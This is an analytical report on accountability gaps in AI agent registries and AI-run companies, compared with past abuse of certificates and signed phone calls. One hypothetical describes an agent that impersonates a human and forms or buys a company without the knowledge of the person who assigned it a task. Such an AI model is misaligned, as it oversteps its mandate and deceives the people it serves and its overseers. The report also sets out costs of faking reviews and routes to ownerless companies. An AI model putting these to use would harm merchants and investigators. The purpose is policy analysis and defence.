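The test flagged 59.2% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, but that is only about 45 wallets. Twenty of these wallets had the same funder and wrote 21,863 of the chain's 29,444 reviews.

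The test can also group unrelated people together. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are programs, but this would not exclude an exchange that pays from an ordinary wallet. It would help to run the same test on randomly chosen Base wallets that had never reviewed an agent. If it flagged most of those too, the 90.6% figure would mean very little.

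The test may also have wrongly flagged some real customers. On Base, 770 reviews cited a payment, and the test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among reviews with no evidence of a transaction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment does not make a review more credible, because nobody verifies the claim. But they also found that 669 of these reviews referred to a real payment on the blockchain. The reviewers might have paid themselves or copied somebody else's reference, but some could be real customers.

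The test also misses operators who fund each wallet from a different source or through a program. Xiong and colleagues traced one such operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewer wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. These wallets are very unlikely to have belonged to independent customers, and their behaviour is better evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone.

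Coordinated reviews can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. The researchers recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged reviews. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, or by almost 16 if the agent had a valid file and declared a service. One would expect this if people were promoting agents that customers might choose. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews had lowered the median agent's score by 9 points, while on Base they made almost no difference. Many reviews on Base use labels such as "contractrisk", so some may come from automated rating services that use several wallets.

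Agents show little sign of building trust by working with one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that ordinary wallets write most reviews and that agents rarely review other agents. In Xiong and colleagues' data, at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task.

### What would 1,000 false reputations cost?

Xiong and colleagues report that the median transaction fee for one review was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The cost of a false reputation therefore depends on how many reviews it takes.

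Xiong and colleagues use an average score of 90 as the threshold for a trusted agent. Suppose an agent has n reviews with an average of m, which is below 90, and no review can score more than 100. The number of perfect reviews it needs is:

k = n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up

For example, an agent with four reviews averaging 80 needs four perfect reviews to reach 90. The median agent in the study needed only one, and so does a new agent with no reviews. The fees for 1,000 new identities would be:

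| Perfect reviews per identity | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |
| 10 | $550 | $42 | $27 |

One review per agent would not impress many people, but ten might, and the operator would need only ten reviewer wallets because each could review all 1,000 agents. These totals exclude the cost of registering the agents and moving money into the wallets. For comparison, SP Trading's director charged about NZ$20 per company, so putting her name on 1,000 companies would have cost about NZ$20,000, excluding the cost of forming them.

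Attacking a competitor can be just as cheap, because the program accepts positive or negative scores with up to 38 zeros instead of limiting them to 100. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews and an average of 99.9, but a single score of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

A relying party does not have to use the simple average. The standard's designers expected people to choose which reviewers to count, and they warned that unfiltered scores were open to Sybil attacks. A merchant that counted only reviewers it already trusted could ignore the 1,000 false reputations, but if the agent is unfamiliar, the merchant may not know any of its reviewers. The designers had hoped that other systems would rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that those systems did not yet exist.

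A false reputation is only worth buying if somebody will act on it. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70 in total, and the mean was $16.74. Xiong and colleagues point out that $0.70 is 259 times the cost of a review, but it is still a small sum. The researchers could not attribute every payment to an agent, so the real amounts may be higher. Still, the figures suggest that most of these agents do not yet handle enough money to attract a serious fraudster.

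### Why bulk registration is not evidence of crime

An entry with no file and no service may have a secret owner, but it has no activity for that owner to conceal. People might register hundreds of identities to reserve them for later, to test software or because they hope the tokens will become valuable. Some agents on BNB Smart Chain advertise that they collect online rewards, which suggests speculation rather than money laundering.

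The payments are also too small to hide much laundered money. Jin and colleagues examined x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. On Base, the payment processors they tracked handled 11.6 million payments in 30 days, worth only about $639,000 in total. At that rate, all of those processors together would need more than two years to handle the $16.5 million that one launderer moved through Wyoming shell companies. A criminal could still send money directly from a wallet, but would not need to register an agent to do that.

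Open registries also come with no promise that anyone's identity has been checked. SP Trading's director committed an offence by giving a false address to a government register. Registering 1,000 agents under ERC-8004 is not in itself a false statement. It becomes deceptive when the person who registered them presents them to a customer as 1,000 independent businesses, or uses false reviews to win an order.

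Neither Liu nor Xiong and colleagues tied an entry to a crime, but their studies were not designed to find one. Liu describes the warning signs in the dataset as a way to screen reviews, not as proof of malicious behaviour. Xiong and colleagues deliberately avoided linking wallets to real people, and they leave to future research the question of whether manipulated reviews have caused financial losses. The police could go further if a suspicious wallet received its first money from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, because the exchange may have the name that is missing from the registry.

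## Can an agent have its own company, and who then owns it?

A blockchain wallet can hold money and an agent's registry entry, but it cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or answer a lawsuit. A company can do all three, and in 2026 people began forming companies for individual agents. An agent can already handle such a company's day-to-day operations, but nobody has shown that an agent can own one. A human almost certainly owns or controls each of the companies formed so far, though a merchant may not be able to find out who that is.

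### Manfred's company

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews identifies it as Aineko LLC, a limited liability company registered in Ohio. The owners of an LLC are called members. Manfred also had a federal tax number, an insured American bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to TradeBytes (2026). ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that as far as ClawBank knew, no AI agent had started and completed its own incorporation before.

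Other accounts make stronger claims. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) claims that no human signed the founding documents or typed answers into the tax authority's website, and reports that Conder calls the result a "zero-human company". The blog Rentier Digital claims that no human was involved in the finances, but also says that "Conder filled a form".

At least one human's details almost certainly went to the state, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the bank, but these accounts do not say whose. The IRS requires a responsible party's identification number, and software has no Social Security number. The bank also had to find out who owned the company. If the forms named no real person, somebody gave the government false information, and Manfred's company would be an ordinary case of forged identity.

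Conder is the obvious candidate. Claw Times describes Conder as the founder of Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio, the same state that registered Aineko. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the three institutions may not all have received the same name.

JBizNews reports that Manfred's online manifesto claimed a bank account before the company's registration in Ohio. An LLC cannot open an account before it exists, so any earlier account belonged to someone else.

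An agent could plausibly have filled in the forms, which are short and available online. ClawBank says that Manfred did so without a direct instruction, though Manfred was using tools that ClawBank had built for forming companies. But completing the paperwork does not make an agent the owner of a company, just as a clerk at an incorporation service does not own the companies they register.

### A separate company for every agent

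Meow, a San Francisco business banking start-up, launched a commercial service for this kind of paperwork on 28 May. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) explains that a customer can ask a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT to form an LLC, a corporation or a partnership in any US state. In the same conversation, the chatbot can open a bank account, issue a company card and send the first invoice.

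Three weeks later, Meow advised operators with several agents to give each one its own LLC. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) gives three reasons. Separate companies keep each agent's income and expenses apart. If a customer sues over one agent's mistake, they usually can't collect from the other agents' companies. And if an attacker takes over an agent, the attacker can spend only what is in that agent's company account. Crawford thinks the arrangement is excessive for someone with a single agent, or several agents that do the same job for the same customers.

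These are respectable reasons, and owners of ordinary businesses have long separated their ventures this way. The second looks less attractive to a customer, though. Crawford suggests a parent company should own each agent's LLC and collect its revenue on whatever schedule the operator chooses, so a merchant who wins a lawsuit against the LLC may find very little in its account. Courts can sometimes make the owner pay, such as when the owner mixed the companies' money, but the merchant would have to argue for that in court as well.

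According to Crawford, Meow asks the customer four questions, about the type of company, the state, the name and the beneficial owner. The customer then verifies their identity through Plaid, a firm that connects apps to people's bank accounts. The process takes about fifteen minutes. If the check works as described, Meow is stricter than many of the incorporation services in the email experiments.

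So a company that an agent forms through Meow should have a real person's name attached to it, and an investigator with the right legal powers could start from that name. But this safeguard, like Britain's check, would not stop a nominee from naming himself as the beneficial owner. Crawford does not describe any test of whether the named person controls the company.

Crawford also doesn't mention a limit on how many LLCs one person may own. At fifteen minutes each, forming fifty would take twelve and a half hours. Crawford writes that the time and cost of forming an LLC "went to zero", which is an exaggeration, since states charge fees. A registry that counted each company as a separate principal would record fifty principals, and only Meow and its partner bank might be able to notice that they shared an owner.

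Arvanaghi also promotes the service to founders abroad, and says Meow already accepts customers from places including the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Panama. A company that a foreign founder forms in Delaware is American, so it no longer has to report its owners to the Treasury.

By default, Meow does not let an agent move money on its own. The customer has to decide which kinds of payment to allow and up to what amount. These settings protect the customer from the agent, but they don't protect a merchant from a customer who wants the agent to commit fraud.

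### Could a company have no owner at all?

An agent's LLC normally has a member, who is either a human or another company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that it might not need one. Bayern developed the argument the following year, and it works like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
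2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The person resigns as a member and does not appoint a successor.

The LLC owns the software, and the operating agreement obliges the LLC to follow the software's decisions. The software could then, for practical purposes, hold property and make contracts in the company's name, although it never becomes a legal person or owns anything itself.

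The difficulty is in the fourth step. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't replace it. The act lists rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them.

Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that LLC law does not offer software this route to legal personhood. The uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is strange to suppose that the agreement could keep a company in existence forever after the last member has left. A judge could also ask whether a legislature that set a 90-day limit meant to let people avoid it with one sentence in a private contract. Scherer's argument seems stronger,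 but neither side can cite a court decision that settles the question.

A memberless company could also survive for a while because no one noticed. Delaware does not collect the names of an LLC's members, so the departure of the last one would not appear in the state's records. If the AI agent kept paying the annual tax and the registered agent, the company would look like millions of others in those records. A court might rule against it, but only if someone brought a case.

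Circular ownership avoids the 90-day problem. In an example from the Tax Justice Network, John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now has an owner, but no human appears in the chain. John probably still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so he is the beneficial owner through control. If an agent did those jobs and John gave up all control, there would be no human beneficial owner to find.

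### Blockchain companies and AI personhood

Some US states have passed laws for organisations that run partly on software. Vermont created a form of LLC for blockchain businesses in 2018, and Wyoming passed a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in 2021. Holders of a DAO's digital tokens usually vote on what it does, and programs on a blockchain carry out the decisions. As first enacted, Wyoming's law allowed a DAO to declare itself "algorithmically managed", provided that people could still change its programs.

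These laws make it easier to hand a company's management to software, but the company still has members. A DAO's members may be as hard to identify as the owners of entries in the open agent registries. Wyoming's law dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, which should remove abandoned DAOs but would not affect one run by an active agent.

Other states have passed laws that prevent AI systems from being legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and each law also covers animals and features of the environment. These laws barely affect Bayern's argument, because the legal person in that argument is the LLC. Utah's personhood law does not apply when a human owns an LLC there and follows an AI's advice on every decision.

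A state that wanted to stop software from running companies would have to regulate who may manage them. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, proposed barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and from owning property. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against someone who listed a human nominee as manager and left the decisions to an agent.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

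Delaware is considering the opposite approach. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager. AICs could exist only within a supervised 30-month trial. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

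In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that agents will do business whatever the law says, so it is better to give them a legal form that a court can reach. Both have a stake in the plan, since Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry and the Secretary of State would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial.

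The draft addresses Bayern's argument by requiring every AIC to have exactly one member and dissolving any AIC that has none. The operating agreement cannot change that rule. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest form of circular ownership.

The draft does not clearly prevent two companies from owning each other. If an ordinary Delaware LLC is the AIC's member and the AIC later buys that LLC, there is no human in the ownership chain. The state's record of the AIC would not change, because its member would still be the same LLC. The committee could end the AIC's participation if it found out and objected, but the draft does not require anyone to report a change in who owns the member.

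An individual can be the member of an AIC under the draft's general rules, but only Delaware companies and similar entities can apply to join the trial. Every AIC in the trial would therefore have another entity between it and any human owner. Applicants would have to supply contact details and disclose the criminal and regulatory history of their key personnel, but the draft never mentions beneficial owners.

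A registered agent would have to keep the name and contact details of an individual who represents the member. It would also need a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 clients that are not AICs, which would exclude a one-person agency set up just to serve a few dubious AICs. But the Secretary of State would decide later what identity checks registered agents must make, and many registered agents are incorporation services.

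People who deal with an AIC would learn more about it than they would about an ordinary Delaware LLC. The public certificate would name the member, and a transfer to a new member would take effect only once the certificate was amended. Before doing business, the AIC would have to give the other party the member's contact details, the date the trial ends and instructions for making a complaint. Most of what applicants tell the committee would not be public, although other government agencies could see it.

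The member would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts. In return, the member would have to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, with enough cash to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and a creditor could enforce that duty. The member would also lose its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

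The draft also covers acts that no human intended. An agent is presumed to have intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen, so a victim could sue the AIC without having to prove what was going on inside the software. However, the amount available would depend on the AIC's capital and its member's. If the member were a company with little capital that had spent its money since joining the trial, its duty to top up the AIC would be worth very little.

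TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the liability shield too generous and poorly justified. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield works like any LLC's. The AIC's shield is stricter in that it requires a minimum amount of capital, which an ordinary LLC does not need. But it is also looser, because creditors of an adequately capitalised AIC could not reach its owner by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument, as creditors of ordinary companies sometimes do.

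Someone planning a fraud would have little reason to apply. An ordinary LLC already offers limited liability, and an agent can run it without a committee's approval, a minimum balance or a warning to customers, so the AIC's rules would mostly bind operators who were willing to identify themselves.

### Would competition between governments block a remedy?

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, accepted Bayern's argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), but expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism, where algorithms have the greatest advantage over humans because prison doesn't deter them. Governments would struggle to identify these companies, since they often don't know who controls the companies they register. A ban by one government would achieve little, because the companies could move to another jurisdiction, and some jurisdictions will want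 their fees.

Delaware's plans give this argument some support. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. The Secretary of State told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also warn that if the United States does not offer agents a home, the agents' business will move offshore. They use the same competitive pressure LoPucki described as a reason to go first.

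But the draft's contents count against the strongest version of LoPucki's claim. A state competing only for fees would not require a committee's approval, exclude banking or dissolve companies without members. Congress could also override the states by setting one rule for all fifty. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

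Tax havens are a better test, because no single legislature governs them. Incorporation services there did well in the email experiments, which suggests that outside pressure can overcome competition for fees, at least when the countries applying it control something the havens need, such as access to banks. If an economy too large to blacklist welcomed companies without human owners, LoPucki's pessimism would look much more reasonable.

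### Four cases and three tests

Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network describes four ways AI can be involved in a company. For each, we can ask who owns, controls and benefits from the company. The table also includes circular ownership, which does not need AI.

| Case | Who owns it? | Who controls it? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human uses AI to forge an owner's identity | An invented person on paper, the human in reality | The human | The human |
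| A human uses AI to form companies automatically | The human, or whoever buys them | The human, or the buyer | The human, or the buyer |
| A human forms a company and lets an AI control it | The human | The AI makes the decisions, but the human may be able to replace it | The human, if the company pays out its profits |
| An AI forms and controls a company | Nobody, a false name or another company | Perhaps no human | Perhaps whoever gave the AI its original task |
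| Two companies own each other | No human | Whoever runs them | Whoever receives their money |

In the first two cases, all three tests point to a human, so the difficulty is finding that person. AI makes the forgery more convincing or the companies cheaper, and Knobel compares the cases to nominees and shelf companies. Meow's service belongs to the second case. Manfred more likely belongs to the second or third case than to the fourth, where ClawBank places it.

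In the third case, a founder with no technical knowledge simply pays for an AI's services. The founder still owns the company and so meets FATF's definition, which covers anyone who ultimately owns or controls it. Knobel argues that the founder has no real influence over the company's decisions and so does not control it, but this takes too narrow a view of control. A shareholder who can dismiss a chief executive controls the company in an important sense, even without understanding the chief executive's work. An owner who can switch off the agent, replace it or empty the company's account has at least as much power.

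Ownership and control both fail to identify a human behind the company only when the human has given up both the shares and the ability to intervene. ACAMS Today describes how that might happen by accident. Somebody asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to sell shoes to test whether people like them. To do so, it impersonates a human and forms a company, or buys a shelf company. The person who wanted a shoe owns no shares and may not even know that the company exists.

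Under FATF's standards, a bank that cannot find anyone who qualifies as a company's beneficial owner through ownership or control must identify the company's senior manager instead. If an agent manages the company, that manager would be a piece of software.

An agent that could not pass an identity check might pay someone to form the company for it. The records would then name a human and look the same as when a nominee fronts for another human. SP Trading's director did not know who was giving her orders, and she would not have known if they had come from an agent.

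### Should whoever benefits count as an owner?

For the fourth case, Knobel proposes extending the definition of a beneficial owner to any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. People will presumably keep using AI to make money for themselves, so even when nobody owns or controls the company on paper, someone is probably receiving its profits.

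The proposal works well against circular ownership. If Companies A and B own each other but pay for John's house, the payments lead to John, whoever signs the contracts. It would also help with nominees, who typically earn a small fee while the profits go elsewhere. Investigators already trace payments for this reason, and a broader definition would give them a legal basis for treating the person who ultimately receives the money as an owner.

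It is less useful when a company registers, because a new company has paid nobody yet, and an owner who intends to hide will not disclose that he plans to take the profits later as a loan or an inflated consulting fee. Knobel recognises that a passport would not be enough and that registers might have to collect information about assets, bank accounts and payments. That would demand far more from honest small businesses, only a few years after the United States abandoned a much simpler form as too burdensome.

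The word "benefit" would also need a limit, because employees, lenders, landlords and customers all benefit from a company. Limiting it to people with a right to share in the profits is sensible, but a dishonest owner would then take the money in some other form. A wider definition could include people who had no idea where their money came from. If an agent decided to give its profits to a hospital, for example, it would be strange to register the hospital's patients as the company's owners and unfair to hold them responsible for the agent's crimes.

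Knobel hopes that the benefit test would always leave at least one human who could be liable for the harm an AI-run company does. The test cannot guarantee this, because an agent might spend everything it earns on computing power, or keep the money in a wallet and never pay anyone. The test would then find no owner in the case for which Knobel proposed it. It is worth having as a third way to identify an owner, but a company would still need a person who had accepted responsibility for it before it began trading. Knobel's later proposal, a verified and liable human for every company, comes closer to that.

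### Is a company with no human possible now?

A determined person could probably come close to giving an agent its own company today. They could form an LLC in a state that does not record members, sign an operating agreement that puts the agent in charge, give it enough cryptocurrency to pay its bills, and then resign or set up circular ownership. Whether the company still legally existed would depend on the state and perhaps on a judge, but the agent could keep trading in its name until somebody objected.

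It would be hard to keep the founder's name out of every record. A bank would ask for it, and so would the Internal Revenue Service if the company needed a tax number. A company that used only cryptocurrency might avoid the bank, and some incorporation services would not ask for identification. But that company could not deal with anyone who required a bank transfer or a verified business.

Knobel suggests that companies without humans may already exist and that nobody is checking for them. That is possible, but there is no confirmed example, and Manfred's company is weak evidence because its promoter has not shown that the paperwork lacked a human name. Companies with hidden human owners, by contrast, are common and cheap. An investigator who finds an agent running a company with no visible owner should therefore assume that a human owner is hidden until there is good evidence that none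 exists. Otherwise, hidden owners would have a strong incentive to blame the AI.

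## Have earlier identity systems been abused through shell companies?

Yes, and in the clearest recent case, the makers of a family of malicious programs registered companies over seven years, mostly in Panama, and used them to obtain certificates that made their software look trustworthy. But many criminals get such certificates by impersonating real companies instead. In a well-known case involving phone calls, a phone company vouched for callers it had not checked, so nobody needed a shell company.

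Website certificates, software signing and signed phone calls all work somewhat like agent registries. One firm checks an applicant, and strangers' computers rely on the result. People study these three systems because they failed, so their histories show how abuse happens but not what share of identity systems are abused. A fairer sample would also include systems that nobody writes about because nothing went wrong.

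### The other Stripe, Inc

An ordinary website certificate shows only that the applicant controlled the domain. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the issuer also confirms that a legally registered company controls the site. Browsers used to display that company's name beside the address.

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll formed a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments firm Stripe is a Delaware company, and a name taken in one state is still free in another. The Kentucky company's public record, the Secretary of State's *Stripe, Inc*, lists a single authorised share and gives a registered agent's address as its main office. Carroll then applied for an extended validation (EV) certificate from the issuer Comodo, which granted it about 48 hours after he formed the company. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll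 as saying that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour on the work.

The application passed because everything in it was true. Helme explains in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that Carroll owned a registered company and controlled the domain, as the rules required. The rules also state that a certificate is no assurance that its holder is honest or safe to do business with, and GLEIF now attaches almost the same disclaimer to its company credential. Apple's Safari browser made the problem worse. Willison reports in *Extended Validation is Broken* that it hid the web address and displayed only the company's name, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a convincing domain.

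The PKI Consortium (2019), which represents certificate issuers, defends EV certificates because they also contain the company's jurisdiction and registration number, which together identify exactly one company and give a victim somewhere to start. Carroll disagreed, writing that "any method that ends up giving users a legal entity is fatally flawed", as CyberScoop reported. That goes too far for AI agents, because software can compare registration numbers every time, which a person will rarely do. Two companies with the same name therefore need not confuse a well-designed agent. But the registration number still would not reveal who was behind the Kentucky company.

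### Who decides that a true entry is misleading?

Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) says Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018, which Carroll put at least four months after it was issued. Helme then paid for a replacement from GoDaddy, which revoked it overnight. Comodo later apologised because Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. It also changed its policy to focus on deceptive, criminal or harmful uses of a shared name.

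The industry's rules required an issuer to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of finding it "misleading". In Hardeman (2018), *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, a discussion on Mozilla's policy mailing list, participants argued about whether accurate information could mislead. Hardeman thought it could, because people who see the name Stripe expect the payments firm. Others replied that Carroll's company had as much right to its name as the larger one. An issuer that checks only whether a company exists has no principled way to settle this, and wrongly revoking a certificate takes an honest company's website offline.

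Comodo's next decision suggests its new policy didn't settle the matter either. Another researcher, James Burton, had formed a British company called "Identity Verified", using a genuine address and identification. Burton recounts in *Final part of phishing with EV* that Comodo issued the company a certificate within hours, then revoked it because users could misread the name.

DigiCert, a rival issuer, had a more systematic defence. According to Rowley and Hollebeek of DigiCert, it compares each EV request with the certificates it has already issued. If another customer holds one for an organisation with the same name, DigiCert stops the request and normally asks that customer to confirm it. The first significant conflict arose when researchers applied in the name of Stripe, Inc. The check protects well-known names, but it would not stop a shell company with a new name.

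Browser makers eventually made the company's name less prominent. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Google hid the name from 1% of users of the standard version of Chrome for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Both groups submitted forms, filled in card details and left pages at about the same rates. The team also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain login pages, some with the wrong country code beside the company's name. At most 8% of any group mentioned it.

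Apple had already removed company names from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Google decided to move Chrome's to a panel that opens when the user clicks the padlock, according to Chromium, the project behind Chrome. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* dates Chrome's change to September 2019 and a similar one in Firefox to October. These changes made a misleading certificate less useful but did not improve the check behind it. They may not have prevented much fraud, since Carroll's certificate was a demonstration and few users had noticed company names anyway.

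### Buying a signature for malware

Software publishers use a different kind of certificate, which lets Windows confirm who signed a program and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature can help malware get past antivirus programs and Windows warnings. An EV certificate was especially useful because SmartScreen, a Windows filter, immediately trusted programs signed with one.

Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, found four main sellers of code-signing certificates on criminal forums. The more active sellers charged $350 to $500 for ordinary certificates, and extended validation (EV) certificates cost $1,600 to $3,000. One seller opened an online shop, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. In that time, the shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150.

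The seller claimed all the certificates belonged to British companies. Kozák and colleagues searched a collection of signed malware for certificates that matched the shop's stock by issuer, country and date, and found five. The companies named in them were young, some only about a month old, and most were not mainly software businesses. The researchers could not tell whether criminals had formed these companies or impersonated their real owners.

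Other evidence does not settle which method is more common:

- Kim's 2017 study found 72 certificates with stolen keys, 22 that criminals had obtained by impersonating real companies and only five issued to shell companies, according to Trend Micro's *Where Is the Origin*.
- Intrinsec's *The EV Code Signature Market for eCrime* (2024) considers new companies the likelier source, given how many certificates were on sale. It found a forum user offering to register a British company for $899, and a certificate seller who claimed never to use the same company twice.
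- Walton (2025), in *The history of AppSuite*, an investigation for the security firm Expel, reports that most criminals impersonate existing businesses. Walton draws on a database of more than 1,500 organisations whose names appear on abused certificates.

Walton's evidence is better, since Intrinsec mostly infers from the size of the market. But any count may miss shell companies, because their owners have every reason to keep quiet, while a real business can complain when it discovers a certificate in its name.

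Impersonation can be easy, too. Intrinsec describes banking malware with a valid EV certificate in the name of a German company, MR Software GmbH. The issuer granted it in May 2024, almost a year after the company closed.

### Fourteen companies and 26 certificates

Walton's main case is BaoLoader, malware that its makers disguised as PDF editors and other everyday programs. Antivirus firms had mostly treated it as a nuisance, but recent versions contained a backdoor. Walton concludes that its makers registered companies themselves and bought certificates directly from issuers. The appendix lists 26 certificates in the names of 14 companies, eight from Panama and the others from Malaysia, the United States and the British Virgin Islands.

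When issuers revoked the certificates of Apollo Technologies, the makers signed their software as Caerus Media. After issuers revoked the Caerus certificate too, the makers obtained two more for Onestart Technologies, a company they had registered in the United States.

Six of the Panamanian companies had registration numbers within 30 of one another, which suggests that somebody formed them at about the same time. They had names such as Astral Media, Blaze Media and Drake Media. The pattern is hard to miss when the applications are side by side, but an issuer that saw only one would have had little reason to be suspicious. The makers spread their applications across issuers, and Eclipse Media alone got certificates from four of them.

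This is the closest parallel to an agent registry that accepts companies. The companies existed, so checking the company register would have confirmed them, and each new company gave the makers a clean identity.

### Why revocation came too late

In the largest study of the problem, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 11,797 certificates from trusted issuers that had been used to sign malware. Issuers had revoked 17.6% of them, compared with 24.3% in the much smaller 2017 study. Revocations were concentrated among certificates issued after 2019, so issuers may be paying more attention. But old malware can remain dangerous, because a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after its certificate expires unless the issuer revokes the certificate.

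Sometimes the issuer can no longer revoke an abused certificate. A revocation notice must be signed, and on Windows the signature should come from the same certificate the issuer used to sign the abused one. If the issuer's certificate has expired, the issuer may have had to destroy the key needed to sign the notice. Zhao and colleagues found this or a similar obstacle for 39% of the abused certificates that remained unrevoked.

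Issuers also failed to recognise returning customers. In one case, Sectigo revoked two certificates after antivirus programs detected malware in June 2021. The same holder then used fake identities to obtain 16 more from Sectigo, which revoked only seven of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to distinguish stolen company identities from invented ones, and counted 193 certificates with stolen identities and 125 with invented ones. These figures do not measure the use of shell companies, because the researchers classed an identity as stolen if the company appeared in OpenCorporates, a large database of registered companies. So they would have counted a properly registered shell company as a victim of identity theft.

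Shorter certificate lifetimes may not solve the revocation problem. Microsoft's signing service issues certificates that last 72 hours, but Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that had been using the service since at least May 2025. The group created more than 1,000 certificates, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities, and charged customers $5,000 to $9,000 to sign their malware. Attackers used the signed files against hospitals, schools, governments and banks, among others. Zhao and colleagues had found little abuse of Microsoft certificates, but their data ended in 2024.

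Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 of the certificates and disrupted the group in May 2026, about a year after it started. Three days was long enough to sign a program, and in the data from Zhao and colleagues, malware signed under a stolen or invented identity took an average of 25 to 39 days to appear on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files.

The best sign of progress is that the price of an EV certificate had risen to between $2,000 and $6,000 by 2024, while Intrinsec still found ordinary certificates for about $300. Intrinsec also saw a seller raise prices and blame tougher screening by issuers. Stricter checks probably made abuse more expensive, though higher demand could also have raised prices. But the checks did not end the abuse. Zhao and colleagues report that malware signed with certificates from trusted issuers increased fourfold from 2010–2016 to 2017–2023, although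 their sampling method may explain part of that increase.

### When a phone company vouches for a stranger

A caller can make someone else's number appear on a phone's display. To make this harder, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, requires phone companies to sign calls digitally under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call on the network also gives it one of three ratings, depending on how much the company has verified. The top rating, "A", means it has verified the caller's information and their connection to the number. The company receiving the call can check the signature but has to trust the rating.

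On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who was not involved. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a marketing firm called Life Corporation, which used Lingo Telecom to send the calls. Lingo told the FCC that it had transmitted 3,978 calls, and it gave all of them an A rating, CyberScoop reported. Authorities put the total at about 9,581.

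Lingo had not independently checked whether Life Corporation's customers could use the number, according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. The valid signature did more harm than no signature would have because, as the FCC (2024) concluded, the false rating made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

The Kramer case shows how a check fails when each firm relies on the one before it, though it is not a shell-company case, because Kramer, Life Corporation and Lingo were all identifiable. Visa's agent scheme, in which "enablers" submit other firms' details, could have the same weakness if nobody repeats the enabler's checks.

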